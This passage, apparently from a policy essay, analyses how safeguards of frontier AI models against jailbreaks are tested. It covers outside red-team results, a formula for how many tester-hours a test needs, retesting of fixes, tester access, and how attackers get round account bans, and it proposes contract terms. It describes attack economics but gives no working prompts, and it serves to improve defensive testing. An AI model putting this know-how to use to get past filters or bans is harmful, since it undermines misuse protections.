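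The most detailed recent results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Three outside organisations tested its protections against hacking:

| Tester | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; 11 possible breaks |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
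| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two questions |

Trajectory Labs spent much more time trying to break the model than UK AISI had needed to break earlier systems. But Anthropic itself decided what the 11 possible breaks meant. After reviewing the transcripts, it classed one as permitted work. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit, and the remaining four did so only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well by themselves, which would make the breaks unimportant, but it does not present this as a test result.

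Anthropic may be right, and there are good reasons to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use in an attack and how easy they are to find. If the developer applies the scale to its own model, though, it is judging its own work. An outside tester who disagreed with the classification would need a way to say so in public.

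The card's account of these tests mentions no outside retest of a fix. There was little time for one, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks later, on 9 November.

### How many hours a test needs

A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how long the testers tried. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 200 tester-hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, about 1 in 200. A 40-hour test would then find nothing about 82 percent of the time (0.995 to the power of 40).

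The chance of missing the jailbreak is e^(−t/T), where t is the length of the test in tester-hours, T is the average time to find a jailbreak, and e is about 2.718. With T at 200 hours, the chance of a miss in a 40-hour test is e^(−40/200), again about 82 percent. To cut that chance to 5 percent, the test must last about three times T, or about 600 hours, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05.

The next table applies the formula to three models, assuming eight-hour days:

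| Length of test | Jailbreak takes 5 hours on average | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester for one week (40 hours) | Under 0.1% missed | 82% missed | 96% missed |
| One tester for 20 business days (160 hours) | Under 0.1% | 45% | 85% |
| Three testers for 20 business days (480 hours) | Under 0.1% | 9% | 62% |
| Three testers for 25 business days (600 hours) | Under 0.1% | 5% | 55% |
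| Three testers for 12 weeks (1,440 hours) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 24% |

A fixed test length therefore becomes less informative as safeguards improve. If a model took five hours to break on average, one that was 40 times harder would take 200. A one-week test would almost certainly find a jailbreak in the older model but would miss one in the newer model about four times out of five. The developer could then report a clean result, and readers would not know how much of the improvement was real.

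By the same formula, if a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 took 25 hours to find on average, a 74-hour search would miss it about 5 percent of the time (e^(−74/25)). Trajectory Labs' result is therefore good evidence that the average for its team and its tasks is above 25 hours. It is weak evidence that the average is above 200 hours, because a 74-hour search would miss a jailbreak with an average of 200 hours 69 percent of the time.

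These calculations make several assumptions:

- A universal jailbreak exists.
- The chance of finding it stays constant.
- The testers are as skilled as the attackers.
- One person's hour is as good as another's.
- The safeguards do not change during the test.

Testers learn as they work. If a team needed 30 hours to understand a filter before it had any chance of success, only ten hours of a 40-hour test would count, and the chance of a miss would rise from 82 to 95 percent. Teams may also try their best ideas first, in which case the last of the 600 hours would add less than the formula predicts. Skill varies a lot between teams, so a developer that picks a weaker one will get a report with fewer findings, even if everyone involved is honest.

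A better-funded attacker can also break the assumptions by putting in more hours. The ten professionals in the EU Code's model-theft scenario would put in about 4,800 hours over three months. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average, three testers working for 20 business days would miss it 62 percent of the time, while the ten professionals would miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

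Attackers can also work faster. If better tools cut the average time to success from 200 hours to 20, an attacker would succeed in a 40-hour week about 86 percent of the time. Attackers can also spend money instead of labour. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tester with only a week and an ordinary account can't represent an attacker who can run a method like that around the clock.

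The chance of a successful attack also grows with the number of attackers. If 1,000 people each spent one hour on a model that takes an average of 200 hours to break, the chance that they would all fail is less than 1 percent. Once one of them publishes a working method, everyone else can use it without searching for their own.

### What retesting adds

Fixing a jailbreak may improve a model only slightly. Suppose Cedar, the imaginary developer, has a model with five separate weaknesses, each of which would take 1,000 hours to find on average. Testers would need about 200 hours to find any one of the five. Birch, the imaginary testing firm, finds one and Cedar fixes it. Four weaknesses remain, so the average time to find the next jailbreak rises only to 250 hours.

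If Cedar checks its fix by repeating Birch's attack, the model will pass, but the other four weaknesses will remain untested. OpenAI does regression testing on Astra, which means checking that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, and also runs new rounds of automated attacks with its own systems. Regression tests are worth doing because old weaknesses sometimes come back. An outside retest should also give the testers additional hours to adapt to the fix, since a real attacker who found the old method blocked would try to get around the new filter.

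Birch's results would also be more useful if it kept testing after its first success, because the time between successes gives some idea of how many weaknesses remain. Five successes in 200 hours would suggest a much more vulnerable model than one success in the same time, but a report that mentioned only "a universal jailbreak, since fixed" would look the same in both cases.

### How access changes the result

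More access can make an hour of testing more productive. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only a model's outputs cannot audit it properly. The paper considers many kinds of audit and covers fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals as well as attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* has some direct evidence on safeguards. One defence relied on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. Automated attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent with it, so a tester who didn't know about the check would have overestimated the defence. In the tests of filters, the attack also received the filter's confidence score, which ordinary customers normally can't see.

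It is less clear that testers need the model's weights to attack its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks using a model's internal computations were still unreliable on language models, although one succeeded 96 percent of the time against one defence. They generally recommend methods that work directly on text. The human competitors succeeded in every case with limited information. White-box access may matter more for other questions, such as whether a model is hiding an ability.

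*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that testers can query an AI system repeatedly, that the answers show how the system would really behave, and that this access carries fewer risks than deeper forms. Casper and colleagues can accept these points. Black-box attacks on the finished product are necessary because criminals will face that product, but a clean result from these attacks alone leaves more doubt than one from tests that also use deeper access.

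More access can also shorten a test. If seeing how the filters respond to each message doubled testers' hourly chance of success, a test would need about 300 hours instead of 600 to reach the same 5 percent chance of a miss. A developer in a hurry to release a model might prefer sharing that information to running a longer test. Sharing it raises the risk of leaks, but testers who know the successful attacks already hold the most dangerous information.

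### Advantages that real attackers lack

Testers can also face fewer obstacles than criminals. A criminal who sends thousands of requests for hacking help may lose their account, but a developer may exempt invited testers from bans so that the test can continue. Testers don't have to hide their identity or fear arrest, and they may get free computing power and help from the developer's engineers. A jailbreak that takes testers six hours might therefore take a criminal much longer.

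Developers rely on such obstacles as part of their defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stricter refusals for accounts the company considers high risk, and monitoring across a user's conversations. Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse. A test with these layers switched off measures the model and its filters, but understates how well a customer-facing service is protected. If UK AISI's testers were exempt from bans, its published times probably underestimate how long an ordinary criminal working alone would need.

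The size of the advantage depends on how easily an attacker can replace a lost account. Suppose an attack needs 6,500 requests, about as many as Trajectory Labs sent, and the developer closes each account after 100 suspicious requests. The attacker would need 65 accounts, which would cost $1,300 at $20 each. That would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group. Identity checks would raise the cost, and so would a system that recognised the same person behind several accounts. Bans also do little against the many people who copy a published jailbreak and need only a few requests.

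The testers' advantages do not necessarily make up for their shortage of time, because a deadline ends their work, whereas a ban only slows an attacker down. It would be better to run the test in two parts, one with bans suspended to measure the filters and another with ordinary accounts, unannounced like the attacks in bank tests.

### Terms that an instrument would need to set

A law, code or contract that asked for adaptive testing would need to specify at least the following:

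- **Knowledge of the defence.** The developer describes every safeguard before the test starts and lets testers see how the filters respond to each message.
- **Freedom to adapt.** Testers choose and change their attacks without approval, and the developer does not read their prompts or patch the model against them during the test.
- **Version.** Testers attack the model and filters that customers will use. Any material change before release triggers a further test.
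- **Effort.** The contract sets a minimum number of tester-hours and a computing budget, and explains which attacker they represent.
- **Accounts.** One part of the test suspends bans, and another part leaves them in place.
- **Fixes.** After a fix, testers get fresh hours to attack the new safeguards, as well as checking that the old jailbreak no longer works. They continue searching after their first success.
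- **Judging success.** The parties agree before the test on what counts as a universal jailbreak or a serious narrower one. The testers apply the definition, and the developer may publish its disagreement.
- **Reporting.** The published report gives the hours, the access, the version, the number of jailbreaks found and whether anyone retested the fixes. It leaves out the methods.

The required amount of testing would be the hardest term to write. A fixed number such as 600 hours would be more than needed for a model that breaks in five hours and too little for one that takes 1,000. An instrument could instead set a goal, such as a 95 percent chance of finding any universal jailbreak that takes up to 200 hours on average, and base the required hours on that goal. Testers could also stop early if they found a serious jailbreak and the developer decided not to release the model.

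The goal would need regular revision, because attackers' tools improve as well as developers' filters. Someone other than the developer would also need to set it, because a developer could choose a weak attacker to defend against, much as it can now write an undemanding safety framework and then pass an audit against it.

Finding qualified testers would be harder than paying them. They are already scarce, and a team of three would need five weeks to complete 600 hours of testing on each model, before any retests. At an assumed $300 an hour, that work would cost $180,000, about 0.04 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which Illinois's audit law starts to apply.
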